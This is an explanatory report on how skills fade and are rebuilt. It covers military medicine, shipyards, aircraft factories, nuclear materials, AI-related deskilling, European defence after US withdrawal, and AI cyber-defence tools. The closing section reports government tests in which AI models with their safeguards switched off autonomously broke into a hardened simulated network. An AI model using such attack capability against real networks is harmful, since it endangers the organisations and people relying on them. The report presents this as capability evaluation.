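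People usually relearn a skill faster than they learned it the first time. A reservist who fails a test after two years away may need only a short course, while a recruit needs the full one. This helps explain why Germany in the 1930s and Japan in the 1950s brought back veterans whose training was years out of date.

### Battlefield medicine between wars

Military doctors call the peacetime loss of their skills the Walker dip, after Alasdair Walker, a former surgeon general of the British armed forces. According to *Avoiding the Walker Dip* (2026), an article from the US Military Health System, Walker found this pattern as far back as the Napoleonic Wars. Medical teams became very capable during each war and lost much of that skill before the next, so death rates could rise until they relearned it.

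Stephen Ferrara, a senior American defence health official, links the dip to an estimated 106,000 avoidable American deaths "since World War II". The estimate must include deaths during that war, because fewer than 100,000 Americans have died in combat since 1945. Ferrara doesn't explain the calculation. Lost skill can't account for every avoidable death, since some wounded soldiers die because nobody can reach them.

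In *History and its relevance to contemporary and future leadership* (2024), Martin Bricknell, another former British surgeon general, describes a loss of organisation as well as of individual skill. By 1945 the British Army had control posts that directed casualties to suitable hospitals. Bricknell recounts how the army lost this system over the next 50 years and recreated it under another name during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. In 2006 the army also brought back a tourniquet it had issued in 1918, with Velcro as the only change. Descriptions of the wartime system had been in the archives, but few people read them.

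The US military awards surgeons points for each operation according to its value as preparation for war, and sets a threshold for readiness. *Analysis of Surgical Volume in Military Medical Treatment Facilities* (Dalton, Remick and colleagues, 2022) reports that the share of general surgeons who reached the threshold fell from 16.7 per cent in 2015 to 10.1 per cent in 2019. Operations that earned points in military hospitals fell by a quarter over the same period. The percentages imply that the number of surgeons rose from about 580 to 670, which left fewer of these operations per surgeon.

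The pandemic made this worse. *Changes in Surgical Volume in Military Medical Treatment Facilities* reports that military hospitals offered 36 per cent fewer points in 2020 than before the pandemic, though this figure leaves out surgeons' off-duty work and placements in civilian hospitals. The threshold also measures practice rather than results, so a surgeon who misses it may still operate well.

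Jeremy Cannon, a trauma surgeon who served in both Iraq and Afghanistan, told a US Senate committee that American forces took three to four years to develop a trauma system in those wars and another five to six to bring it to its best (Cannon, 2025, *Statement by Colonel (Dr.) Jeremy W. Cannon, USAFR (Ret.)*). Cannon was asking Congress for reform and had reason to stress the danger. But the enemy in those wars had no aircraft to bomb the hospitals, which made it easier to learn. Cannon warns that a large war could bring as many as 1,000 casualties a day for at least 100 days.

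The United States keeps military medical teams in practice during peacetime by placing them in busy civilian hospitals, where they treat gunshot wounds and car crash injuries every week. Few other military specialists can practice this way, because civilian life has no equivalent of tasks such as commanding a tank brigade.

### Shipyards and an aircraft factory

By the 1930s, aircraft makers had noticed that each doubling of total output cut the labour needed per aircraft by about 20 per cent. This "learning curve" counts an aircraft built ten years ago the same as one built last month, which assumes that experience never fades. In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple tested that assumption on Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships that American yards mass-produced during the Second World War. Many yards made almost the same ship, but they started at different times and worked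 at different rates. In the researchers' formula, a yard's experience could shrink each month unless new production replaced it.

Researchers found that shipyards lost about 15 to 25 per cent of their experience a month, according to the physicist César Hidalgo, quoted in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. At those rates, a yard that stopped building would have between 3 and 14 per cent of its experience left after a year.

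*How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) used original records from the US National Archives and allowed for changes in the types of ship each yard built. It found much lower rates than earlier work, and said they "may well be zero". Hidalgo gives Thompson's figure as 3 to 6 per cent a month and concludes that an idle yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is true only at 6 per cent, since at 3 per cent it would take almost two years.

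Not all of the productivity gains in Liberty shipbuilding came from learning. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found that estimates of learning changed after accounting for investment in yards and machinery, and that some of the extra speed came from lower quality. Researchers who attribute gains from new equipment to experience can easily misjudge how fast experience fades.

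Lockheed's L-1011 airliner provides a better test, because its production rose and fell sharply, between 4 and 42 aircraft a year. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* uses the labour hours for each of the 250 built from 1970 to 1984. The 112th took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. The hours then rose again to a second peak at the 181st aircraft, in March 1980, an increase that an ordinary learning curve can't produce.

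Benkard used the same kind of formula as the Liberty ship researchers:

experience this month = δ × experience last month + aircraft built last month

δ (delta) is the share of its experience that a firm keeps from one month to the next, so a firm with a δ of 1 forgets nothing. Benkard's best estimate was 0.96, a loss of 4 per cent a month, which would leave 61 per cent after a year. Each doubling of experience cut the labour needed per aircraft by 35 to 40 per cent. At these rates, the next aircraft after a year without production would need roughly 36 to 43 per cent more labour. Benkard tested other explanations, including a 1977 strike and the effect of building several models at once, but none fitted the whole record as well.

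A company can lose know-how even if none of its workers forget anything. Lockheed laid workers off when orders fell and often couldn't get the same people back. Union rules let senior staff move into other jobs, so a single vacancy could shift as many as ten people into work they had to learn. A country that has lost know-how this way might recover faster by tracing its former workers than by training new ones. Only about 70 per cent of Lockheed's production experience carried over to a shorter version of the same airliner, even though it was built in the same plants.

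The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* presents work by the economists Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, who argue that researchers have overstated forgetting and that simpler disruptions explain much of the extra cost. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed production costs at McDonnell Douglas, a rival aircraft maker. A laboratory study, *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, found that the amount people forgot depended on how much they had learned and how much time had passed, which gives Benkard's formula some support.

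The table shows the main estimates on one scale. The first two rows are approximate because they convert the half-lives in the 2025 review into constant monthly rates.

| What faded | Loss per month | Left after a year without practice |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in movement skills | about 10% | 28% |
| Speed in movement skills | about 5% | 53% |
| Liberty ship yards, 1990 estimate | 15–25% | 3–14% |
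| Liberty ship yards, Thompson as Hidalgo reports it | 3–6% | 48–69% |
| L-1011 factory | 4% | 61% |

A loss of 3 to 6 per cent a month is a reasonable working range for an organisation that has stopped a complex task, though the figure for a particular yard or factory could be close to zero. None of these studies followed anyone through decades of disuse. They don't account for the roughly 25 years Japan took after its aviation ban to field a supersonic fighter of its own design, since most of that delay had other causes.

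### Know-how that nobody wrote down

Percentages are less helpful when the work depends on a skill that only a few people have. For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) interviewed American bomb designers. The designers had computer programs and decades of test data, but they relied on judgement to decide when to trust a calculation, and they had learned that judgement by working beside older colleagues for years. The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, so new designers could no longer check their judgement against an explosion.

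MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stopped and a generation passed, the world would in a sense have "uninvented" nuclear weapons. It could still make them, but it would have to reinvent part of the craft. As evidence they pointed to countries that had tried to copy existing bombs. Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and first tested one in October 1952, more than five years later, even though British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. The original American project had taken about three years. Part of the difference was that Britain was much poorer and had to build its own plutonium plant.

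Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American nuclear warheads, including the W76 carried by submarines. The plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stopped making it in 1989. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that when the government decided to refurbish the W76, it had kept few records of the process and almost all the experienced staff had retired or left. The government built a new facility, but the first batches failed. Solving the problem cost about $69 million and delayed the first refurbished warhead by about a year.

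Los Alamos later explained the failure in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal*. One of the original ingredients contained an impurity that was essential to the finished material. The modern supply was purer, and the new process removed the impurity altogether. The original workers did not know the impurity mattered, so better notes or longer interviews with retired staff would not have revealed it. Chemists found it by comparing the old and new materials, and production resumed in 2008, 19 years after it stopped.

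The US Navy's return to navigating by the stars was much easier. Satellite positioning is far more accurate, and the Naval Academy dropped its training in celestial navigation in 2006. The navy later grew concerned that an enemy could jam or hack the satellite system, so it brought the subject back for ships' navigators in 2011, and the academy resumed basic lessons in 2015. The method was in textbooks, sextants were still on sale, and the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it. But a few lessons are only an introduction, and an officer who has to fix a warship's position from a moving deck under a cloudy sky also needs practice at sea.

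The speed of recovery in these cases depended more on whether anyone anywhere still had the skill than on how long it had gone unused. A government can check this cheaply in peacetime by asking a team to perform the task from existing records without help from retired staff.

### What happens to skill when AI helps

People who keep doing a job can still lose practice at it when a machine takes over part of the work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known medical evidence. It studied four Polish clinics that introduced software to mark suspicious growths on the live video of a patient's bowel. The clinics still did some examinations without the software, and the study compared those from the three months after it arrived with examinations from the three months before. The 19 doctors, all experienced,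 found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. This is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a likely range of 1.6 to 10.5.

Lost skill may not explain the whole fall. Patients weren't randomly assigned to aided or unaided examinations, so the two groups may have differed. The clinics also became much busier, with 1,382 examinations in the second period. Even with the software, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before it was introduced, which suggests that the patients or the workload had changed. The doctors were still doing colonoscopies regularly, so if the software did worsen their performance, they may have been searching less carefully rather than forgetting how. That habit might disappear within weeks of losing the software,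 but the study didn't test this.

Experiments on programmers have measured how well they learn skills rather than how fast they lose them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz immediately afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent, an effect size of about 0.74. The AI group finished the task about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. People who asked the assistant for explanations scored better than those who let it write the code, but they chose their own approach and may have been more curious to begin with. The experiment covered a single session, so it can't show whether the gap would last.

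An earlier trial with beginners was more encouraging. Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023) taught programming to 69 people aged 10 to 17, some of whom could use an AI code generator. When tested without it a week later, the AI group did slightly better than the others, though again the difference could be chance. The AI group had also practised changing code by hand between the tasks where they could use AI, which may have protected their skills.

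Evidence on security analysts, who look for intruders in computer networks, is weaker still. A 2025 benchmark by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gave 148 analysts simulated alerts to investigate. Those with an AI assistant worked 45 to 61 per cent faster and were 22 to 29 per cent more accurate. The benchmark did not test how well analysts work without the assistant after using it, which is what a government that might lose access needs to know. The research firm Gartner has forecast that overdependence on automation will erode basic analytical skills in three-quarters of security teams by 2030, but this forecast does not measure any loss that has already occurred. A useful experiment would take the assistant away from some teams for a week every few months and compare them with teams that always had it.

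Together, the studies give fair evidence that people learn less when AI does the work for them, and weak evidence that experienced people lose skills. These findings are not nearly enough to support the broader claim that AI weakens humanity as a whole.

### A simple model of loss and recovery

The following model is an illustration, and its rates are not estimates for any real country. Let S be a society's skill at some defensive task, from 0 (none) to 1 (full skill). Each month it loses a share d of the skill it has and regains a share g of the skill it lacks:

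S next month = S − d × S + g × (1 − S)

Suppose a protector does most of the defending, so that d is 3 per cent, while a little training keeps g at 1 per cent. A society that starts with full skill has about 71 per cent left after one year and 31 per cent after five. Skill levels off at g/(d + g), or 1/(3 + 1) = 25 per cent, where losses equal gains. Doubling the training would raise g to 2 per cent and this level to 40 per cent.

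Then the protector leaves and the society starts practising seriously. If it loses no more skill (d = 0) and closes 5 per cent of the remaining gap each month, the gap after n months is 0.75 × 0.95ⁿ. It falls to 0.20 after about 26 months, by which time skill has risen from 25 to 80 per cent.

That result is sensitive to small losses. If 1 per cent of skill disappears each month because trained people leave, recovery takes about 47 months. Skill can then never rise above 5/(1 + 5), or 83 per cent, so the final gains come very slowly.

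The model also assumes that a society with hardly any experts can teach as fast as one with many. A more realistic version makes g depend on the number of teachers. If g is 5 per cent at full skill and falls in proportion to S, a society at 25 per cent skill at first closes only 1.25 per cent of the gap each month. The table shows how many months it takes to reach 80 per cent skill with no further losses.

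| Skill when rebuilding starts | Unlimited teachers | Teachers in proportion to skill |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 | 28 |
| 25% | 26 | 50 |
| 10% | 30 | 72 |

Letting skill fall from 50 to 10 per cent adds a year to rebuilding if teachers are unlimited, and almost four years if they are scarce. Scarcity lengthens the delay because the first graduates have to become instructors before training can speed up. Foreign instructors can shorten this stage, as the Americans did for Japan's police reserve in 1950, but only if another country has the skill and is willing to teach it.

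## Europe and Ukraine as American protection shrinks, 2025–2026

An American officer has held NATO's top military post in Europe since 1951, so no serving European officer has run the defence of the continent without American direction. In 2025 the Trump administration began pressing Europeans to take over their own non-nuclear defence, and in 2026 it started to withdraw forces. European governments already have large armies, rising budgets and a working arms industry, but they built all of these assuming American help.

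### What the United States has withdrawn

In 2025 the United States cancelled a deployment to Romania. Foreign Affairs' *The Coming Crisis of NATO Deterrence* (2026) reports that in May 2026 it announced that about 5,000 troops would leave Germany, and cancelled the deployment of a long-range missile battalion to Germany and a brigade of 4,000 to 5,000 troops to Poland. The White House has suggested that other forces may still go to Poland. The cut in Germany followed a quarrel between President Donald Trump and Chancellor Friedrich Merz over the American war with Iran, so German planners could hardly have anticipated it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *In Ankara, Europe Faces an Accelerating U.S. Decoupling From NATO* reports that the withdrawal from Germany was to take six to twelve months.

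The United States also reduced what it would send in a war. Under the NATO Force Model, each member promises forces that the alliance's commanders can count on in a crisis. An American envoy told allies at a closed meeting in May that the number of US fighter jets in this pool would fall by a third, according to a Spiegel article cited in Wacket and Pasquini's *US to cut strategic bombers and warships available to NATO* (2026). The table gives the figures from ANI's *US to Slash NATO Air Power in Europe* (2026), which relays a New York Times report.

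| American aircraft promised to NATO | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| F-16 and F-15E fighters | 150 | 100 |
| Maritime reconnaissance aircraft | 26 | 15 |
| Refuelling tankers | 8 | 0 |

A missile submarine and an aircraft carrier are also leaving the pool, and the Council on Foreign Relations says the number of strategic bombers may fall by half. General Alexus Grynkewich, who commands both NATO and American forces in Europe, said "an unhealthy co-dependence" on the United States was to blame.

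On 18 June the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a six-month review of American troops and bases in Europe (CBS News, *Hegseth announces review of U.S. forces in Europe, blasts "shameful" NATO allies*, 2026). In August the Pentagon sent each ally a questionnaire about its military spending, its arms industry and what it could contribute to joint operations. *'European Hunger Games'* (Cook, 2026) reports that the questionnaire also asked on what terms American forces could use each country's bases and airspace. Spain had closed its airspace to aircraft fighting Iran that spring, and Italy had turned away American bombers.

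Forecasts of the review's outcome have varied widely. In September NBC reported options for withdrawing 25,000 to 40,000 of roughly 80,000 troops, according to Großwald's *Pentagon Options Would Withdraw 25,000 to 40,000 US Troops From Europe* (2026). By mid-November allies expected a cut of about 5,000, mostly in Germany. The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026) says the Pentagon was considering a smaller cut because it liked the rise in European spending and had realised how much its war with Iran depended on European bases. European officials told Cook that Hegseth's recommendations, due on 1 December, were late, and the Pentagon had published nothing by then.

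In 2025 Congress barred the Pentagon from cutting its forces in Europe below 76,000 troops without consulting allies and analysing the risks. Großwald points out that the law tied this minimum to funds for fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September. Even the mild option might take the total below the minimum, since removing 5,000 troops from 80,000 leaves 75,000. But both numbers are rounded, and the 5,000 may be the troops already leaving Germany.

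European governments have competed for the remaining American troops. Vytautas Leškevičius, a former Lithuanian envoy to NATO, compared the contest to the "Hunger Games", in which young people fight one another to survive. Poland and Romania have argued for at least two years that they are the best hosts, and an official told Cook that Estonia had been competing with its neighbour Lithuania. The rivalry is understandable, because an American battalion is available now and a European replacement may take years. But moving a battalion from Germany to Lithuania adds nothing to Europe's own capacity.

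Defense Priorities' *Stop bargaining with Europe start leaving* (2026) argues that the presence of American troops weakens Europeans' incentive to reduce their dependence. It recommends a timetable for withdrawing all of them, and argues that this is safe because Russia poses little threat beyond Ukraine. Some historical evidence supports the point about incentives. In *Balancing Act*, Priebe, Pollmann and colleagues (2025) studied West Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan after limited American reductions in the 1960s and 1970s, and found that they generally spent more on defence and worked more closely with their neighbours. However, most of the American protection stayed in place while they adjusted. If Defense Priorities has misjudged the Russian threat, a full withdrawal would give Europeans their strongest incentive to rearm when they were least able to defend themselves.

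### The trillion-dollar estimate

In May 2025 Ben Barry and colleagues at the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a research institute in London, estimated what it would cost European NATO members to replace the main American conventional forces committed to Europe. In their scenario, a ceasefire ends the fighting in Ukraine in mid-2025, and the United States starts to leave NATO to concentrate on Asia. Russia rebuilds its army and could threaten the Baltic states as early as 2027.

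Buying the equipment would cost an estimated $226 billion to $344 billion, depending on its quality. Europe would also have to replace about 128,000 American troops. This is more than the United States keeps in Europe because it includes reinforcements who would arrive in a crisis. The estimated total was about $1 trillion.

The IISS's trillion-dollar estimate covers buying the equipment and then running and maintaining it over an assumed working life of 25 years. Press accounts often report the 25 years as the time the job would take, but Europe could in principle have every aircraft and ship in service much sooner.

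Subtracting the purchase price leaves running costs of $656 billion to $774 billion, or about $26 billion to $31 billion a year. European NATO members spent some $454 billion on defence in 2024, so the running costs would have added only 6 or 7 per cent to their budgets. The purchases would be harder to afford, because governments would want them all within a few years. The estimate also leaves out the American nuclear arsenal.

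### Fighting without American help now

A year later Stewart (2026), in *A European Way of War Without the United States*, also from the IISS, asked how European forces would fight if war broke out immediately and they had to fight without any American help, including commanders, troops, intelligence, missile defence and nuclear cover. Stewart presents this as the most dangerous case rather than a likely one. It could happen even if the United States stayed in NATO, because a war elsewhere could absorb its forces. The fighting with Iran has already used up interceptors that Europe might need.

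European NATO members have at least as many weapons as Russia in several categories. But without American support, according to Stewart, they would lose the ability to make those weapons work together. American satellites and aircraft supply much of the intelligence, and American staff combine it into one picture and match targets to weapons. With a less complete picture, European commanders would be slower to see where Russian units were gathering. They would have to spread their troops along several possible lines of attack, leaving fewer soldiers where the attack came.

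Long-range missiles would help less than their numbers suggest. European forces have hundreds of them rather than thousands, and could hit fixed targets such as bases, but would seldom find a moving supply column in time, so more Russian reserves would reach the front intact. European air forces also lack the weapons and practice to destroy Russian air defences quickly, so ground troops could expect air support only for short periods.

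Ports, fuel depots and air bases would be more exposed. Stewart writes that NATO's upper layer of missile defence, which intercepts ballistic missiles at high altitude, "would effectively disappear". This slightly overstates the loss, because Germany put its first Israeli-made Arrow 3 interceptors into service in December 2025, but one country's system cannot cover the continent. Commanders would have to split their supplies among many small, hidden stores, and everything would move more slowly.

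A European army in this position would fight defensively, giving up speed to avoid an early defeat. It would try to hold ground and wear the attacker down until Europe's larger economies could produce more weapons and units. Masala (2026) reaches much the same conclusion in *How can a ‘Europeanized NATO’ defend Europe with reduced American support?*, a Brookings Institution paper, and suggests using drones to make up for the shortage of soldiers. Armies short of surveillance aircraft might even go back to finding the enemy with foot patrols. Masala warns that a long defence uses up equipment and ammunition quickly, so it would fail without full stockpiles.

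The 2011 air campaign in Libya gives some evidence for this assessment. European aircraft flew most of the strike missions, but they relied on the United States for refuelling, surveillance and targeting help, and several countries ran short of guided bombs. Libya's air defences were weak, and American and British missiles had already wrecked them.

Europeans would also have to agree with one another while under attack. Stewart recalls that in 1999, at the end of the Kosovo war, NATO's American commander ordered British troops to block Russian forces at Pristina airport. The British general there refused, reportedly saying that he would not start a third world war. National governments can already veto or restrict operations, and they would probably do so more often without a dominant ally to settle disputes. They might disagree most over strikes inside Russia, which Stewart and Masala expect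 to raise fears of nuclear escalation.

The danger depends heavily on whether American support ends before a Russian attack or during one. If it ended well before, Europeans would have time to rearrange their commands and find substitutes for some of what they had lost. If the two happened together, they would have to reorganise while fighting.

### How long each part would take to replace

Masala, a professor at the German armed forces' university in Munich, finds Europe "broadly on track" to replace the conventional equipment that the United States is withdrawing. Governments have ordered tanks, fighters, drones, surveillance systems and long-range missiles, and much of the American equipment may have a European substitute by the end of the decade. The rebuild would then have taken seven or eight years, counted from Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

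The year 2029, which appears throughout this debate, was originally an estimate of Russia's readiness, not Europe's. Masala explains in a footnote that most intelligence services expect Russia to have a fully equipped army of 1.5 million by then. Europe's warning time would end that year, and its equipment may arrive at about the same time or slightly later. Under the IISS scenario, in which Russia could threaten the Baltic states in 2027, most of that equipment would arrive too late.

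The table combines the two assessments. Stewart looks two to three years ahead and Masala to about 2029.

| Function | If war came now | Expected recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks and combat aircraft | Numbers comparable with Russia's | Larger fighter fleets in 2–3 years; most American equipment replaced around 2029 |
| Ammunition | Uneven stocks, resupply takes months | Output rising within 2–3 years |
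| Long-range strike | Hundreds of missiles, few moving targets found | Larger stocks in 2–3 years |
| Surveillance | Thin and slow | Better coverage in 2–3 years, from satellites and drones |
| Soldiers | Too few for a long war, according to Masala | Doubtful without conscription |
| Command and integration | Slow, by negotiation between governments | No date; slower than equipment |

Stewart and Masala seem to disagree about whether Europe has enough forces. Masala lists "mass", the ability to concentrate enough combat power in one place, as one of Europe's two main gaps, and doubts that better pay and conditions will attract enough volunteers. Stewart thinks Europe already has enough people and equipment to contest a Russian offensive. The disagreement is partly about time, because an army can have enough soldiers to meet the first attack but too few to replace its losses a year later.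 Neither says how many soldiers Europe would need.

They agree that command will take longest to rebuild, because for decades Europeans have learned to run large campaigns inside American-led headquarters. Masala writes that without the United States, Europeans will be "brainless" for the foreseeable future, and sees little discussion of who could take over. Britain and France are the only candidates in this view, because they know American methods well and have nuclear weapons. It is uncertain whether they have enough trained officers and whether other countries would accept their lead.

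Stewart expects Russia to adapt too, by hiding its forces better, strengthening its air defences, and using sabotage or small attacks to find out which governments are least willing to fight.

### Who would command

European officers are taking charge of all three of NATO's joint force commands, the headquarters that would direct large regional operations. Britain will lead the one in Norfolk, Virginia, and Italy the one in Naples, while Germany and Poland will take turns leading the one in Brunssum, in the Netherlands. The United States is taking over the maritime command from Britain, so Americans will lead the land, air and naval headquarters. An American will also remain supreme commander.

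In *Europe's Defense Dilemma*, a report for the Council on Foreign Relations, Fix and Fiott (2026) describe three ways in which Europe could organise its defence if American disengagement continues:

| Model | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| More European NATO | Europeans lead conventional defence; the United States keeps its nuclear guarantee | Still depends on Washington |
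| European defence union | The EU builds its own structure on Article 42(7), its mutual defence clause | Europe would have to build much of the military structure |
| European defence coalition | A lasting group of willing states, including Ukraine | No central planning or decision-making |

Fix and Fiott expect some combination of the three options. They consider the first least disruptive, the second better if the Americans leave mostly or entirely, and the third most flexible in a crisis. A coalition could act without waiting for every NATO or EU member to agree, but it would have to borrow permanent staff and headquarters from one of those organisations.

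Even the first model has a problem with the supreme commander's job. The American general who holds it also heads US European Command, and this double role connects NATO's nuclear planning to the American forces that hold the weapons. A European could not simply take over both jobs. One compromise would make a European the supreme commander and an American the deputy.

Handing over the joint commands looks like a sensible way to rebuild experience, since European generals can practise while American help is still available. But they will gain less if American staff keep doing the difficult work of combining intelligence and choosing targets. The Brussels research centre CSDS (2025) warned that a clean American exit would leave Europe "commandless" and might break NATO into regional groups. Stewart thinks a smaller group, such as the British-led Joint Expeditionary Force, could react faster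 than the whole alliance but could not replace it.

### Buying weapons from the departing protector

RAND, an American research organisation, studied how France, Germany, Poland and Britain would respond to a reduction of American forces. Its October 2026 report found that a rapid, uncoordinated withdrawal could push allies away from American weapons, according to Scanlon's *Hasty US exit from Europe could drive allies away from American arms* (2026). *美智库警告* (2026), an article on the study in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that allies would first have to fill urgent gaps with weapons that are ready to buy, usually from American companies, and would turn to European suppliers only later.

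Germany has bought American arms partly to keep the United States committed to its defence. If the United States withdrew abruptly, that effort would have failed, and Germany would have one less reason to favour American firms. France has done the most of the four countries to avoid relying on the United States, yet its officials told RAND that in a war its forces would still need American intelligence, long-range strike, air defence and logistics. The United States supplied 58 per cent of the major weapons that European NATO members imported in 2021–2025, down from 64 per cent in the previous five years.

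American weapons need American support long after delivery. The F-35 fighter depends on a shared supply of spare parts and on regular updates to the data it uses to recognise threats. The Patriot air defence system and the P-8 patrol aircraft have similar needs. Stewart expects that without this support, aircraft would spend more time on the ground and their sensors and electronic defences would become less effective. Yet Stewart also counts larger F-35 fleets among the improvements of the next two to three years. These aircraft would strengthen Europe if the United States only sent fewer troops, but they would be much less useful if it stopped cooperating.

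European governments therefore have to choose between getting weapons soon and being able to use them independently. Those closest to Russia have the strongest reason to buy whatever arrives first. An agreed timetable for the handover would have made the choice easier. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Europeans had hoped for one and now fear that the Americans will leave before Europe has filled the gaps. Burchell (2026), in *The Europe Force Posture Review and the Transition to NATO 3.0*, sees closing those gaps during the transition as the real test.

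### Ukraine without American intelligence

Ukraine suddenly lost American help in March 2025, in the middle of a war. Its forces had been using American intelligence to find targets, aim long-range weapons and anticipate Russian attacks. On 28 February, Trump and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy argued in front of reporters at the White House. The United States paused military aid on 3 March, and on 5 March the director of the CIA, John Ratcliffe, confirmed that it had also paused intelligence sharing. The United States resumed both on 11 March, after Ukraine accepted its proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

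Weapons already in Ukraine or on their way softened the pause in aid, but Ukraine could not stockpile intelligence about the enemy, which goes out of date within hours. The clearest military change that week was in Russia's Kursk region, where Ukraine had held territory since August 2024. Russian forces broke through and by 13 March had retaken Sudzha, the largest town Ukraine held there. An unnamed Ukrainian officer told Time magazine that hundreds of Ukrainians had died because of the pause.

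Nobody can check that number from outside, and the loss of Kursk had other causes. Russian drones had been attacking the only good supply road for weeks, and Russian troops were already advancing when the pause began. Accounts differ on whether the Americans withheld all intelligence or continued to send information that protected Ukrainian troops. The pause probably made a bad position worse, but six days is too short, and the battle was too confused, to measure by how much. Elsewhere the front did not collapse, and Ukraine could still use its own drones and European intelligence.

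Ukraine then quickly reduced its dependence on American intelligence, at least by one measure. In January 2026 President Emmanuel Macron said that France was supplying two-thirds of Ukraine's intelligence, whereas a year earlier the United States had supplied the great majority. Macron had reason to present France's role favorably, and his figure does not show which kinds of intelligence Ukraine could still get only from the Americans.

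American satellites warn of ballistic missiles by detecting the heat of a launch almost immediately, whereas ground radar sees a missile only once it has climbed above the horizon. A Russian Iskander can reach its target within minutes, so even a short delay may leave people no time to get to a shelter. Air defence crews also lose time, and some Patriot radars cover only part of the sky, so they have to be facing the right way.

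Fix and Fiott report that the United States suspended intelligence cooperation with Ukraine in October 2026, particularly these early warnings. American officials deny that any pause occurred. Ratcliffe had publicly confirmed the March 2025 pause, so Ukraine at least knew then what it had lost. A disputed interruption is harder to deal with, because missing warnings could result from a decision, a technical fault or a delay in passing them on. Comparing when each launch occurred with when Ukraine received a warning would help settle the dispute, but both sides have reasons to keep such records secret.

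Without those records, no one can say how many people died because a warning failed to arrive. Casualties also depend on how many missiles Russia fires, what it aims at and how many interceptors Ukraine has left, all of which change from week to week.

Europe has no quick substitute for American missile warning satellites. France and Germany agreed in October 2025 to develop a joint warning system with satellites and ground radars, but it will take years to build. Until then, the Europeans who now supply much of Ukraine's other intelligence will, like Ukraine, depend on American warnings of missile attacks on their own cities.

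## Withdrawal of AI defence tools from governments and allies, 2026

European governments rely on American companies for the best AI tools for protecting computer networks, much as they rely on American satellites for missile warnings. In June 2026 the US government cut foreigners off without notice from two of the strongest of these tools, both made by Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models. In practice, the order cut Americans off as well. In a separate dispute that began in February, the Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using Anthropic as a supplier.

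### Finding flaws and repairing them

Every large program contains mistakes, and some of them, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider crash a machine, steal data or take control. Defenders try to find vulnerabilities before attackers do. The software's maker then writes a repair, called a patch, that every user has to install. Until recently, only a few experts could find the hardest vulnerabilities.

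In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another flaw was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. By 22 May Anthropic and about 50 partner organisations had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, according to a later update on the project.

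Most of these findings seem to be real. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers, and found 6,202 serious vulnerabilities. The company and six outside security firms had checked 1,752 of them and confirmed more than 90 per cent of those, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*.

Repair was much slower. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities to open-source maintainers by 22 May, but only 97 had confirmed patches. Partners have therefore begun using the model to write patches and check new code before release, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

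A patch protects everyone who installs it, so a bank in Paris gains when Apple or Microsoft repairs its products with Mythos's help. But without the model, the bank can't search the programs it wrote, and it usually learns of flaws in shared software only when the patch appears. Attackers also study patches to find the flaws they repair. Ieva Ilves, an adviser to Ukraine's digital ministry, argues in an article for the research institute CEPA that AI could shrink the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack from months to days or even hours. An organisation that learns of the flaw late may then have no time to act.

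Attackers also find it easier to automate their work. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says that an attacking program gets a clear signal when a break-in works. Defence often has no such signal, and a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect, so a person has to weigh each step and answer for it. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports his conclusion that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can".

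### How strong the attackers' tools are

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests how well models can attack simulated company networks without human help. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to defeat a small, weakly defended one. AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that the two models, from Anthropic's rival OpenAI, broke into it in every run they completed.

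GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra, released earlier, needed 42.6 hours and $429, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the controls that normally block requests to attack a network. Nobody was defending Zero Energy during the runs, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The results therefore apply to an attacker with an unguarded model and a target that nobody is watching. But many real networks go unwatched at night, and almost any criminal could afford $168.

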